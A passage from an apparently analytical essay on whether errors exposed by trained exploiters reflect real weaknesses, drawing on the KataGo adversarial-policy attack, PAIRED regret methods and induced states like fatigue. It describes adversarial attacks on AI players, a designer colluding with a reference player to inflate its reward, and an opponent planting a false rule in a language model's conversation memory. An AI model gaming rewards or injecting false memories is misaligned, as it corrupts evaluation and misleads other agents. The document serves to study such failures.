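Transfer can rule out one way of manufacturing a mistake, which is teaching the learner a bad habit over many games. An attack that works the first time it is used against a new learner cannot depend on having taught that learner anything in earlier games.

### The attack on KataGo

The most thoroughly studied exploiter plays Go, a board game in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning, then searches through possible continuations. Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines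 before each move.

The researchers froze KataGo and trained an opponent, called an adversary, to beat it. The adversary began with random play and learned only from its own moves. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so it needed to run the network but not to read its weights. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones whenever it won often enough. Later it faced KataGo with more and more search.

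The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Even without search, KataGo is about as strong as a weak professional. Training the adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game while it was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had been trained on. The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

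The researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute, and the new adversary exploited a different flaw. It places a small group of stones that looks lost and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. It then slowly surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning often stays above 99% until one move before the capture. According to the team's Go expert, a human of KataGo's usual strength would easily find the moves that save the ring, and someone who had played for a few months might find them too.

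| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched) | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits (patched) | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits (unpatched) | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits (unpatched) | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo becomes superhuman at around 128 visits. At 10 million visits, it takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

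The passing adversary and the ring adversary both play Go badly. One of the researchers, a novice, beat both. The team also put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It chose its moves as if its human opponents were KataGo, and may have lost some games because of this. Still, it draws few serious errors from most players and a very large number from KataGo, so in the model's terms bⱼ is small and gᵢⱼ is very large.

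The attack transferred weakly to other programs. Without further training, the ring adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both at settings the researchers expected to be superhuman. Even the best humans almost never beat these programs, though, and the adversary was still predicting KataGo's moves instead of those of the program it was playing. Transfer was limited even between versions of KataGo. As the passing adversary specialised in the latest version, its win rate against an older, weaker version fell to about 22%.

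The error recurred against a human opponent. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest on the server, and beat it even after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the attack against several top Go programs.

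### Was KataGo's flaw exposed or manufactured?

By the definitions used here, KataGo's ring error is an exposed weakness. Its network was frozen, so games against the adversary could not change it. It also had a fixed amount of search for each move, so the adversary could not cause the error through fatigue or time pressure. The ring attack also works when a human chooses the moves, so the error does not depend on an exact sequence played by the adversary.

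An experiment much like a replay supports the same conclusion. The Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. When KataGo analysed these positions with 1,600 visits, it ranked a losing move first in all ten, so the error recurred even though no adversary was playing. With 500,000 visits, it ranked a winning move first in eight of them.

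A panel of ordinary opponents would nevertheless have missed it. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited either flaw before. Rings of this kind are normally very rare, and David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that this type of program struggles to judge them. Pelrine's wins don't show that other opponents would have discovered the attack, since he learned it from the adversary. They show that the error recurs once an opponent knows how to bring it about. (KataGo's developers later added such positions to its training, which helped only partly.)

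The passing error would have been easier to find. The researchers tried four simple scripts, including one that played random moves as close to the edge as possible. Playing as White, it won 45% of its games against unpatched KataGo without search. The patch ended almost all the scripts' wins, which suggests that most of them also came from KataGo passing too early. Because no script did well after the patch, they gave no sign of the ring error. A panel with a few very strange players can find flaws that years of sensible opponents have missed, but it will not find every flaw.

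### When a bias needs the right opponent

Human players also make some errors against one type of opponent but not another. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, many studies have found that people tend to repeat a choice that just won and abandon one that just lost. An opponent who knows this can predict their choices. In *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, Sundvall and Dyson (2022) tested whether these habits persist against different computer opponents, using two experiments with 40 people each.

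Each person played four blocks of 90 rounds. In two blocks, the computer chose at random from equal numbers of rocks, papers and scissors. In the other two, 70% of its choices followed a simple rule, such as playing whatever its own previous choice would have beaten. A person who worked out the rule could win far more than a third of the rounds.

Against the random opponent, the two habits disappeared from the group averages. Against the predictable opponent, people won 49% of rounds in the first experiment and 47% in the second. Over both experiments, they made the best choice 60% of the time after a win, 50% after a draw and 43% after a loss. Losses and draws were about equally common, so people had had similar practice with both. The second experiment did not show a significant difference on its own, but a comparison of statistical models favoured the same pattern in both.

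A panel of only random opponents could never reveal this weakness after losses. Every choice against a random opponent has practically the same expected result, so no choice can count as an error. The panel has to include opponents against whom some of the learner's choices are worse than others.

One habit that did recur was a preference for rock. In the second experiment, people chose it 36% of the time, more often than paper or scissors, and the preference did not depend significantly on which kind of opponent they faced. The effect is small, but it seems to come from the players rather than their opponents.

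The group averages also hid differences between people. In one block against the random opponent, 13 of the 40 players changed their choice after a win more often than chance would predict, 6 repeated it more often, and 21 did neither. In each of the four random blocks, only 7 to 11 players showed no bias, so about three-quarters had at least one. Some of these biases are surely accidental, since Sundvall and Dyson ran nine tests per player in each block, but chance alone would produce an apparent bias in only roughly a third of players. An exploiter trained against a single person could use a habit that doesn't show up in the average, so a designer should test whether the error recurs for that person rather than for people in general.

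### Losing to two opponents for different reasons

A learner that loses to several opponents may be making a different mistake against each. *FightLadder* took the strongest Street Fighter program from each of six training methods, froze it, and trained a new exploiter against it. The exploiters won between 88% and 100% of rounds, averaged over three training runs. Even the program from the AlphaStar-style league, which had trained against the league's own exploiters, lost 94% of its rounds.

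Human players then tried to beat the same programs. The programs defended well against some direct attacks, but people could beat them "rather consistently" by crouching in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. *FightLadder* does not report how many games this finding is based on.

Both humans and trained programs could exploit the frozen players, but these results don't show that the same error recurred, because *FightLadder* does not describe how the trained exploiters won. To find out, someone would have to compare the moments when the frozen players lost health and check whether the trained exploiters also relied on low kicks.

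The programs were also not very strong, since the game's built-in scripted opponent could beat most of the two-player programs in the comparison. A program that loses to many opponents may simply make a lot of errors in general, whereas KataGo beat almost everyone except players who used the ring attack. Losses to one opponent are therefore stronger evidence of a specific weakness when the learner does well against the rest of the panel.

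### Tricks that work for everyone

An error can recur against every opponent on the panel and still be manufactured. Suppose an online chess player in a lost position stalls for several minutes. The learner gets bored, opens another browser tab, and when the move finally comes, replies at once and loses a queen. Any opponent who stalls this way can produce the same blunder, though the learner would hardly ever make it in a game at normal pace.

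If some panel members also stall, the errors that stalling causes look like a property of the learner. For example, if stalling raises the learner's blunder rate from 10% to 30% of games and half the panel members stall, the panel average is 20%. An exploiter that stalls in every game then appears to add only 10 percentage points, when it has added 20. If every panel member stalls, the difference between the exploiter and the panel disappears.

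A high bⱼ in the table of learners and opponents is some evidence that an exploiter is stalling, because stalling draws extra errors from every learner. But a skilful opponent who sets difficult problems will also have a high bⱼ. To distinguish the two, the designer can compare panel members who stall with others of similar strength who don't, or replay the position against an opponent who moves promptly.

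Habits that the exploiter taught the learner, such as the early queen raid, also recur against every panel member. The designer should therefore run the panel games before the learner plays the exploiter, or use a copy of the learner frozen before then.

### Weaknesses that only one style reveals

KataGo's rings show the opposite failure, in which a real weakness does not recur because nobody on the panel plays in a way that exposes it. If 2% of possible opponents play that way, a panel of thirty chosen at random has a 55% chance of including none of them. The panel needs about 150 members for a 95% chance of including at least one.

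A solution that takes fewer resources is to train several new exploiters against copies of the learner, starting each from a different point, and see whether they arrive at the same error. But this makes the other failure more likely, because exploiters trained with the same reward tend to discover the same general tricks. They could all learn to stall, for example.

Replays reduce both problems. The exploiter has already reached the unusual position, so no panel member has to know how to get there, and the designer can restore the learner's normal time and let it rest before play resumes. If the learner still errs as often as it did against the exploiter, neither stalling nor fatigue can explain the error. But a replay can miss an error that develops gradually. KataGo's ring takes more than a hundred moves to build and surround, so a replay that starts too late would begin after the game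 was lost. The designer may have to start from several earlier points, with an opponent who knows how to continue the attack.

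## Would a stronger player have avoided the error?

An error that recurs against every opponent on the panel may still reveal little about the learner, because most other players might make it too. A designer can check this by giving the same position to players of different strengths. If stronger players avoid the error, the learner lacks something that others have learned, and a coach can try to teach it. If strong and weak players make the error equally often, the position is hard for all of them.

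### How the error rate changes with skill

Exam designers ask the same thing about their questions. They use *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that relate the chance of a right answer to a person's ability. For a chess position, a common version gives

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(a × (skill − b)))

Here b is the skill at which a player errs half the time, and a, the position's *discrimination*, sets how steeply the error rate falls as skill rises.

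Suppose we measure skill in hundreds of rating points and set b to 15. With a = 0.5, players rated 1200 err 82% of the time, those rated 1500 err 50% of the time and those rated 1800 err 18% of the time. With a = 0.02, the rates at 1200 and 1800 are 51.5% and 48.5%, so an error is almost no evidence of a player's skill. The curve can also be this flat at a much higher error rate. If about 90% of players err at every ordinary rating, a = 0.02 puts b at a rating of roughly 12,500, which no player has.

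The theory also measures how much one position reveals about skill:

information = a² × P(error) × (1 − P(error))

For a player rated 1500, a single position with a = 0.5 is as informative as 625 positions with a = 0.02.

A designer can fit the curve to a database of human games, or to Maia models set to several ratings, as long as everyone has similar time on the clock. The designer can then compare the learner's error rate with the curve. A learner rated 1500 that errs half the time in the steep position plays it about as well as expected for its rating. If it errs 90% of the time, it has either a weakness that most players of its strength don't share or an induced state, and the curve can't show which.

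### Skill, time and difficulty in real games

*Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* compared players of different ratings in identical positions. In some positions, stronger players blundered much less often. In several others, the blunder rate barely changed with rating, and in a few it rose. The stronger players do not seem to have been setting traps. In the examples where the rate rose, the player to move had a forced win and could do no worse than draw, so throwing away the win had no later benefit.

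The study also tested how well different kinds of information predict a blunder. It used 600,000 moves, half of them blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Difficulty of the position | 75% |
| Ratings of both players | 55% |
| Time remaining | 53% |
| All of these | 75% |

Difficulty here means how many sound moves and blunders are available, both immediately and one move later. Blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders, was enough on its own to predict with 73% accuracy whether a player would blunder. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often when 90% of the legal moves were blunders than amateurs rated 1200 did when 30% were.

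Skill mattered more when every player faced the same position. In 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each, the player's rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, both players' remaining time with 54%, and rating and time together with 63%. Someone designing an exploiter should therefore compare players within the same position. These results come from endgames in fast online games, so skill might matter more in a slow middlegame.

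The designer can even make a rough comparison without collecting any games from a stronger player. *Assessing Human Error* found that a simple model fits the average blunder rates well. If a player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, and β is the blunder potential, then

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1) × β)

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online amateurs and c ≈ 100 for elite tournament players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the model gives error rates of about 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the elite players. When 90% are blunders, the rates are about 38% and 8%, so the gap in skill is much easier to see. But the formula always predicts fewer errors from the stronger group, so it can't be used to find positions where error rates stay flat or rise with skill.

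### Paying for the gap

*Regret* is the reference player's result in a situation minus the learner's result in the same situation. For example, in an ending that perfect play would draw, a player could score 1 for holding the draw and 0 for losing.

| | Learner | Reference player | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen ending | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Rook ending | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

An exploiter rewarded with one point for each loss would earn the same from both endings. If its reward were the learner's regret instead, it would earn fourteen times as much from the rook ending, because the learner could gain far more there by playing better.

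*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a training method called PAIRED. It has three agents: a designer that builds tasks, the learner, and a reference player. In the main experiment, the tasks were mazes. The designer placed the learner, then the goal, then obstacles one at a time. Both players attempted the finished maze, and the designer's reward was the reference player's score minus the learner's. The reference player was trained to increase this difference and the learner to reduce it.

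PAIRED rewards the designer most when the reference player succeeds and the learner fails. A designer rewarded whenever the learner failed would wall off the goal, but under PAIRED this earns no reward because the reference player fails too. If quicker solutions score higher, the designer also has a reason to build the easiest maze that the learner still can't solve. Once the learner masters such mazes, the designer has to make harder ones.

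The researchers then tested the learners on human-designed mazes. In one called Labyrinth, learners trained with PAIRED reached the goal in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for those trained by a designer that was trained only to make them fail and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In a harder maze, the PAIRED learners succeeded in 18% of trials and the others in none. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, but PAIRED learners had also solved longer mazes during training.

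Dennis and colleagues also proved that if training reaches an equilibrium, the learner's worst possible regret is as low as any strategy could make it. In this equilibrium, the learner cannot do better by changing its play alone, and the designer and reference player have together found their best response to it. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that training several agents at once may never reach such a point.

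To reduce noise, PAIRED takes the reference player's best score over several attempts and subtracts the learner's average score. This would cause trouble in chess because one success may only mean that the opponent slipped, whereas in a maze it shows that the goal is reachable. With ten attempts at the queen ending, the reference player has a 94% chance of holding at least one draw, so the estimated regret averages 0.74 instead of 0.05. For the rook ending it is 0.80, so the two endings look almost alike again. Comparing averages avoids this problem but requires more games. With 100 games per player in the queen ending, the standard error is about 0.06, which is still larger than the regret of 0.05.

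### Estimating regret without a good reference

True regret compares the learner with the best possible player, which isn't available for most tasks. Training a reference player to stand in for it is difficult. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) found that PAIRED could match other leading methods only when the randomness of the designer's choices was carefully tuned. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reference player can be left with nothing to learn from, which makes for a poor regret estimate. Training a new reference player for every task gives a better estimate but takes a lot of computation.

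Many researchers therefore estimate regret from the learner's own games. One common estimate, *positive value loss*, averages how much better the learner did than it had predicted. Another takes the learner's best past result on a task and subtracts the result it now expects. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) checked both on 2,500 simulated robot navigation tasks. Neither reliably picked out the tasks that the robot could solve only some of the time, and the robot spent much of its training on tasks it had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot's predictions of its own results were too inaccurate. Training on true regret worked well where they could calculate it, so the problem was in the estimates.

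More recent work tries to repair them. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for the learner's errors in predicting what will happen next. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, note that on the hardest tasks a learner tends to do worse than it predicted, a case that positive value loss ignores. Their estimate compares the learner's most optimistic prediction of how it would do during an attempt with what followed. In chess, this would give a high score to a game the learner thought it was winning and then lost.

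That approach depends on the learner's judgment, and an overconfident learner would produce high regret in a hopeless position. Mead and colleagues therefore score any task the learner has never solved as zero. This rule removes impossible tasks, but also any weakness so severe that the learner always fails. KataGo without search lost every game to the ring adversary, so the rule would have discarded KataGo's most serious flaw.

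Rutherford and colleagues proposed a replacement that needs neither a reference player nor the learner's predictions. A task's score is p × (1 − p), where p is the learner's probability of success, so it is highest at 50%. In four test environments, learners trained on high-scoring tasks did better than those trained with existing methods. This works for choosing practice material, but it can't separate the two endings in the example, because the learner holds each 20% of the time and both score 0.16.

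Chess has strong engines, so the designer rarely needs such estimates, but the strongest engine is not always the best reference. Stockfish might hold both endings every time, making the regret 0.80 in each. The score would include everything that separates the learner from near-perfect play, most of which a club player will never learn. A human-like reference rated a few hundred points above the learner would better show what it could learn next.

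### Screening out bad questions

Researchers who write questions to catch out language models have combined regret with item response theory. A question may defeat a model because the model lacks some ability, or because the question is badly written. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example of asking for "a capital of Georgia", which could mean Atlanta or Tbilisi. Knowing more geography doesn't help you guess which answer the examiner wants, so the curve of success rate against ability is flat. "Who founded Tbilisi?" might have the same overall success rate, but knowledgeable people would get it right more often than others.

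Their measure, AdvScore, is

AdvScore = margin / (1 + disagreement) × (1 + discriminability)

- The margin is a skilled human's chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's chance. It resembles regret, with people as the reference and models as the learners.
- Disagreement measures how much the estimated chances of success vary among expert humans.
- Discriminability rises from 0 towards 1 as the curve gets steeper.

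Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four sets of questions, using answers from people and ten language models. Their own set, AdvQA, scored highest at 0.31. AdvQA and another set, Bamboogle, both had a discriminability of 0.93, but Bamboogle scored −0.21 because the models did better than the people. Even when a question has high discriminability, its designer therefore has to check that models do worse than people before concluding that it exposes a weakness in models.

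The penalty for disagreement is weaker than it looks, because the formula never lets it remove more than a third of the margin. On a perfectly flat curve, every expert has the same estimated chance of answering correctly, so there is no penalty, and the question scores near zero because the margin disappears. The researchers used an expert editor and comments from trivia players to cut 399 submissions to the 182 questions in AdvQA, and calculated the AdvScore values only after that selection. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that relying on experts makes the measure hard to apply.

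### Errors that everyone makes

A weakness that stronger players share is still a weakness. In the chess positions with flat curves, stronger players missed the better move about as often as weaker ones, although a database of perfect play confirmed that it existed. A learner who found it would gain an advantage over nearly everyone. If the designer discards every position with low regret, the learner will never practise these positions.

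The problem is worst when the learner and the reference player have had similar training. The Go expert who learned the ring attack beat both KataGo and Leela Zero. A designer who used one program as the reference for the other would have measured almost no regret in those games, although human amateurs can avoid the error. A reference panel should therefore include different kinds of player. The designer should also check with an engine whether a good move exists before dismissing a position as hard. Low regret is a reason to doubt that an error is unique to this learner, but not evidence that the exploiter manufactured it.

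### A reference player that gets help

An exploiter rewarded for regret can also raise it by helping the reference player. Dharna and colleagues report a trial of PAIRED in which the designer could change the resistance of a simulated robot's joints while the robot was moving. The designer seemed to tell the two players apart. It made the task harder for the learner and easier for the reference player, and training failed. The researchers did not establish how the designer distinguished them. The players may have moved differently, which would have let the designer recognise them from their current state. The reference player might also have learned to return to states that identified it.

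In one published PAIRED experiment, the designer could push the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step, and the method still worked. Letting the designer act during play therefore risks collusion but doesn't guarantee it. Collusion is harder in a maze that is finished before play starts, because both players face identical walls.

A chess exploiter chooses a new move every turn, so it could easily treat the players differently. Suppose it plays the queen ending as well as it can against the learner, but deliberately lets the reference player escape every time. Measured regret rises from 0.05 to 0.80, even though the exploiter has found no new weakness in the learner. To prevent this, the designer can let the exploiter choose the position and then have a neutral opponent play it out against both players. The reference player should also be a frozen program that gets no reward when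 the exploiter succeeds. Otherwise the two could settle on strange positions that the reference player has practised and nobody else needs to know.

### Strength is not one scale

A rating summarises results over many kinds of position, and two players with the same rating can have different weaknesses. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* used personal Maia models to identify who had played a set of games. Given one player's moves from 100 games, the method picked the right player out of 400 in 98% of cases. It could also identify players from their mistakes alone. If errors depended only on rating, players of equal strength would have been much harder to tell apart.

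A supposedly weaker player may be the better reference for a particular position. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) looked for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, by comparing it with reference players that included its own earlier versions. The search repeatedly alters a starting situation and keeps the variants with higher regret (*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, 2025). In the situations it found, the reference players scored against TiZero soon after the start about 70% of the time. Stronger references generally revealed more serious weaknesses, but in some situations a nominally weaker one outperformed TiZero.

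With several reference players, the designer can record the regret against each. Taking only the highest value would again reward luck, so a promising position needs a second set of games. For human learners, a narrower measure of skill, such as results in endings, also helps. A player rated 1800 because of excellent opening preparation may play a rook ending no better than someone rated 1500.

### Skill or condition?

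High regret shows that the reference player did better, but the learner may have done worse than usual because the exploiter had worn it down. Suppose the learner in the rook ending holds the draw 85% of the time when rested and only 20% at the end of a long session. Its regret against a rested reference player splits into

0.90 − 0.20 = (0.90 − 0.85) + (0.85 − 0.20)

Only 0.05 of the 0.70 comes from the difference in skill, and the other 0.65 comes from the learner's condition. Rewarding an exploiter for the whole 0.70 would therefore mostly reward it for exhausting its opponent.

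Giving the reference player the same shortage of time or sleep makes the comparison fairer, but the comparison then measures how well each player copes with the strain. To measure skill in the position, the designer has to compare the reference player with a rested learner or a frozen copy of the learner.

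## Was the learner put into a state that caused the error?

When a tired learner misplays a rook ending that it would hold when rested, tiredness causes the extra errors. They are manufactured mistakes only if the opponent caused the tiredness, which makes it an induced state. Tiredness from a bad night's sleep doesn't count, because the learner would have been tired against any opponent.

Difficulty belongs to the position, while a state goes with the learner into the next position. These invented error rates show the two effects separately:

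| | Usual condition | Short of time |
|---|---|---|
| Easy position | 5% | 20% |
| Hard position | 40% | 55% |

If an exploiter gives the learner a hard position and too little time, the error rate rises from 5% to 55%. Difficulty accounts for 35 percentage points of the increase and the time shortage for 15.

The difficulty of a position can also matter more than time pressure in real games. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, players rated 1200 with five to eight seconds left blundered less often than players rated 1800 with about fifty seconds left. The 1200-rated players were in positions where 40% of the legal moves were blunders, while the 1800-rated players were in positions where 80% were. A burst of errors late in a game is therefore weak evidence that the learner was put into a state that caused them, even if the learner had little time left.

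Hard positions also use up the learner's time. An exploiter that sets one difficult problem after another can leave the learner with fifteen seconds on the clock just by playing good chess. The time shortage then causes the learner to make mistakes in easy positions it would normally handle.

### The main kinds of induced state

| State | How an exploiter could cause it | Neutral condition for comparison |
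|---|---|---|
| Time shortage | Reply instantly and keep the position complicated | The learner's usual time at that stage |
| Fatigue | Play on for hours in drawn positions | A similar position early in another session |
| Provocation | Insult the learner in the chat | A game without insults, after the learner has calmed down |
| Distraction | Send messages while the learner is thinking | Silence |
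| Misplaced trust | Offer several sound sacrifices, then an unsound one | The same sacrifice from an unfamiliar opponent |
| Misleading memory | Put a false statement in the record an artificial agent consults | The same record without that statement |

A designer can see from the clock when a learner is short of time, but the other states are harder to observe. Fatigue is easy to mistake for a weakness in endings, because endings come last. A designer can tell the two apart by moving some endings to the start of a session.

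Artificial agents don't get tired or angry, but many keep a memory. Suppose a language model plays chess and rereads the whole conversation before each move. On move 5, its opponent writes that both players have agreed to ban castling. Ten moves later, the agent leaves its king in the centre and loses, though it would have castled without the message.

### Reset and replay

To measure how much a state contributed, the designer returns the learner to the same position in a neutral state and compares the error rates:

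state effect = error rate in the induced state − error rate in the neutral state

This is the alteration term measured by experiment instead of from game records. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose positions from the exploiter's games without looking at which ones the learner misplayed, since some errors disappear in any replay by chance.
2. Record the learner's condition in each position, including its time, how long it had been playing, the messages it had received and the contents of any memory.
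3. Prepare two versions of each position, one with the recorded condition and one with a neutral condition.
4. Choose at random which version the learner gets first.
5. Score the learner's next move in each version and subtract the error rates.

If a learner errs in 70 of 200 positions in the induced state and 30 of 200 in the neutral state, the state effect is 35% − 15% = 20 percentage points, give or take about 8. More than half of the errors in the induced state depend on that state.

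Game records alone can be misleading about whether time pressure caused an error. *Assessing Human Error* found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in exactly the same position. This is probably because people think longer when they don't know what to do, not because long thought causes blunders. *Otter* (2026), which describes a model of human chess play, cites an analysis of 1,600 games that found the opposite, with poorer play when decisions were faster. If the designer sets the clock at random, the time allowed no longer depends on how difficult the player finds the position.

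For an artificial agent, the designer can clear the memory of a frozen copy and replay each position, but an empty memory isn't always neutral. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reports that the Maia models predicted human moves about 3 percentage points better when they received the previous twelve half-moves as well as the current board. An agent trained with a history may also play worse without one. The designer would then overestimate its neutral error rate and underestimate the effect of the state. It is safer to keep the moves and replace the exploiter's messages with those of an ordinary opponent. The designer can then restore the original messages one at a time to find which one caused the error.

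Human learners remember their first attempt, so they need to be retested on another day with matched positions. The designer can pair positions that players of the same rating misplay equally often when they have enough time, or use mirror images. *Assessing Human Error* treats a position as equivalent to its left-right reflection, and to a version with the board flipped and the colours swapped. The left-right reflection is not equivalent if a player can still castle. A learner may recognise a reflection, so it helps to leave several days between the original and its mirror image.

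No two positions match perfectly. If the neutral set is 3 points easier, the state effect will be 3 points too high. Randomly assigning the two conditions within each pair prevents these differences in difficulty from consistently favouring one side.

Using the original game as the induced condition and replaying only the neutral one avoids exhausting or insulting the learner twice. But the learner then always plays the neutral condition second, after more practice, so some of the improvement may come from practice rather than the change of state.

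### Maia's thirty-second rule

The researchers who built Maia excluded moves made under severe time pressure. They ignored Lichess games that gave each player a minute or less for the whole game, because people playing that fast often care more about not running out of time than about finding good moves. From slower games, they discarded every move made with less than 30 seconds left, to avoid moves that were more or less random. They applied the same rules to the training data for a second network, which predicts whether a player is about to blunder. That data still contained 182 million blunders, so people make plenty of mistakes without being in severe time trouble.

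These exclusions make Maia a useful neutral reference. If Maia predicts a learner's blunder, people also make that blunder when they have time to think. Microsoft Research reports that when a player lets a piece as valuable as the queen be captured for free, Maia predicts the exact mistake more than a quarter of the time, and it suggests that players work on their predictable mistakes. Maia's failure to predict a blunder is much weaker evidence that people don't make it when they have time to think, because Maia misses many blunders that players make with enough time.

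An exploiter's designer could copy the rule and give no reward for errors made with less than 30 seconds left. The rule is easy to apply, but the exploiter could learn to aim for errors with 31 seconds left. It would also discard weaknesses that happen to appear late in the game. In three-minute games, where blunders become much more common only in the last ten seconds or so, it would discard many moves that the clock had barely affected.

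Newer models of human chess play account for time pressure. *Otter* found that adding the game format and time pressure improved its predictions by 2.38 percentage points, with gains in all eleven rating bands. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) compared two models in positions with critical time pressure. The model without clock information played too well, losing 14.9 fewer centipawns per move than the human players, while the model with clock information was within 1.4 centipawns of them.

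The same paper describes what amounts to a large reset-and-replay test, using 183,426 positions in which human players had been in time trouble. With the real clock readings, the researchers' model blundered about as often as the humans had. When they gave it plenty of time in the same positions, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%, which is an estimate of how often people would blunder there without time pressure.

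The paper's conclusion that the clock caused the other blunders is too strong, because the researchers changed the model's information about the recent pace of play along with the clock. The model had also learned from ordinary games, in which nobody assigned thinking time at random. If people who get into time trouble also play worse for other reasons, the model may attribute that difference to the clock. A designer could still use the model to decide which positions to test with real players.

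### A robot that insults its opponent

*A Robot's Expressive Language Affects Human Strategy and Perceptions* (Roth, Reig and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an opponent's remarks can make people play worse. In the experiment, at Carnegie Mellon University, 40 people each played 35 rounds against Pepper, a humanoid robot that sat across the table. In each round, the player chose one of eight gates after seeing the reward behind each gate, the penalty if a guard was there and the probability of a guard. Players saw their results only after the last round.

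The robot encouraged half of the players and discouraged the others with remarks such as "I have to say you are a terrible player." Its remarks did not depend on how the person was playing, and it played the same strategy against both groups.

The researchers measured how rationally people played with a model in which

probability of choosing a gate ∝ exp(λ × expected points from that gate)

At λ = 0, the player chooses at random, and a higher λ means the player picks the best gate more often. The estimated λ was only slightly higher for the encouraged group (0.58) than for the discouraged group (0.51). If two gates differ by three points in expected value, the model predicts that an encouraged player would choose the better one about 85% of the time and a discouraged player about 82%. The groups did not differ significantly in how many people beat the robot (15 of the 20 encouraged players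 and 16 of the 20 discouraged ones).

Roth and colleagues concluded that discouraging remarks caused less rational play. But no group played against a silent robot, so encouragement may have helped, discouragement may have hurt, or both may have distracted people to different degrees. Twelve players thought the robot was trying to distract them, including four who had heard only encouragement. People who played the game online in an earlier study had a λ of 0.77, but they had a financial incentive to do well, whereas the robot's opponents received a fixed payment.

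Some of the players returned for a second session in which the robot took the opposite tone:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraged, then discouraged | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Discouraged, then encouraged | 0.39 | 0.49 |

Both groups played more rationally in the second session, whichever tone the robot used, so practice probably mattered. If the insulting robot had always come first, this improvement would have been mistaken for recovery from the insults. In the first session, the discouraged players in this subgroup also did better than the encouraged ones, the reverse of the result for all 40 players. The experiment gives some reason to think that insults affect play, but it can't reliably show how much.

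### Stress can outlast its cause

A learner doesn't return to a neutral state as soon as the opponent stops. In *Acute stress selectively impairs learning to act*, de Berker, Tirole and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 60 people to put an arm in ice-cold or room-temperature water for up to three minutes. An experimenter watched the cold-water group to add social pressure, and everyone knew a second immersion would follow. About half an hour after the first immersion, the cold-water group still had higher levels of cortisol, a stress hormone. A designer who replayed a position a few minutes after a stressful game might therefore mistake a stressed learner for a neutral one.

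Ten minutes after the immersion, the participants began a learning task with four symbols. The correct response was to press a key for two of the symbols and not to press it for the others. Participants had to work out which was which from wins and losses, but the correct response led to the better outcome only 80% of the time. The researchers counted a symbol as learned if a participant responded correctly on more than half of its trials.

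| | Stressed group (of 30) | Unstressed group (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Press to win money | 26 | 30 |
| Press to avoid losing money | 25 | 30 |
| Hold back to win money | 19 | 18 |
| Hold back to avoid losing money | 26 | 26 |

Stress impaired learning to act but not learning to hold back. The gap widened during the task, and de Berker and colleagues think stress interfered with learning from results rather than with producing the action. Testing a single move would miss such an effect. A stressed chess player might find the right move in a familiar position but learn less from the rest of the game.

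It isn't clear how far this applies to games. Cold water is a different kind of stress from a hostile opponent, and de Berker and colleagues note that the effects of stress on learning vary a lot between studies. The experiment is also little help in estimating how many chess errors stress would cause.

### Trust and the timing of an attack

Misplaced trust is harder to reset because it depends on what happened earlier. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, studied attacks on people who make decisions with the help of an AI adviser. They simulated a person who follows the adviser only while their trust is above a threshold. After each decision, trust changes according to

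new trust = α × old trust + (1 − α) × score of the latest advice

Suppose α is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.7. One bad piece of advice with a score of 0.3 lowers trust from 0.8 to 0.55, and the person starts deciding alone. One good piece with a score of 0.9 then raises trust to 0.725, and the person follows the adviser again.

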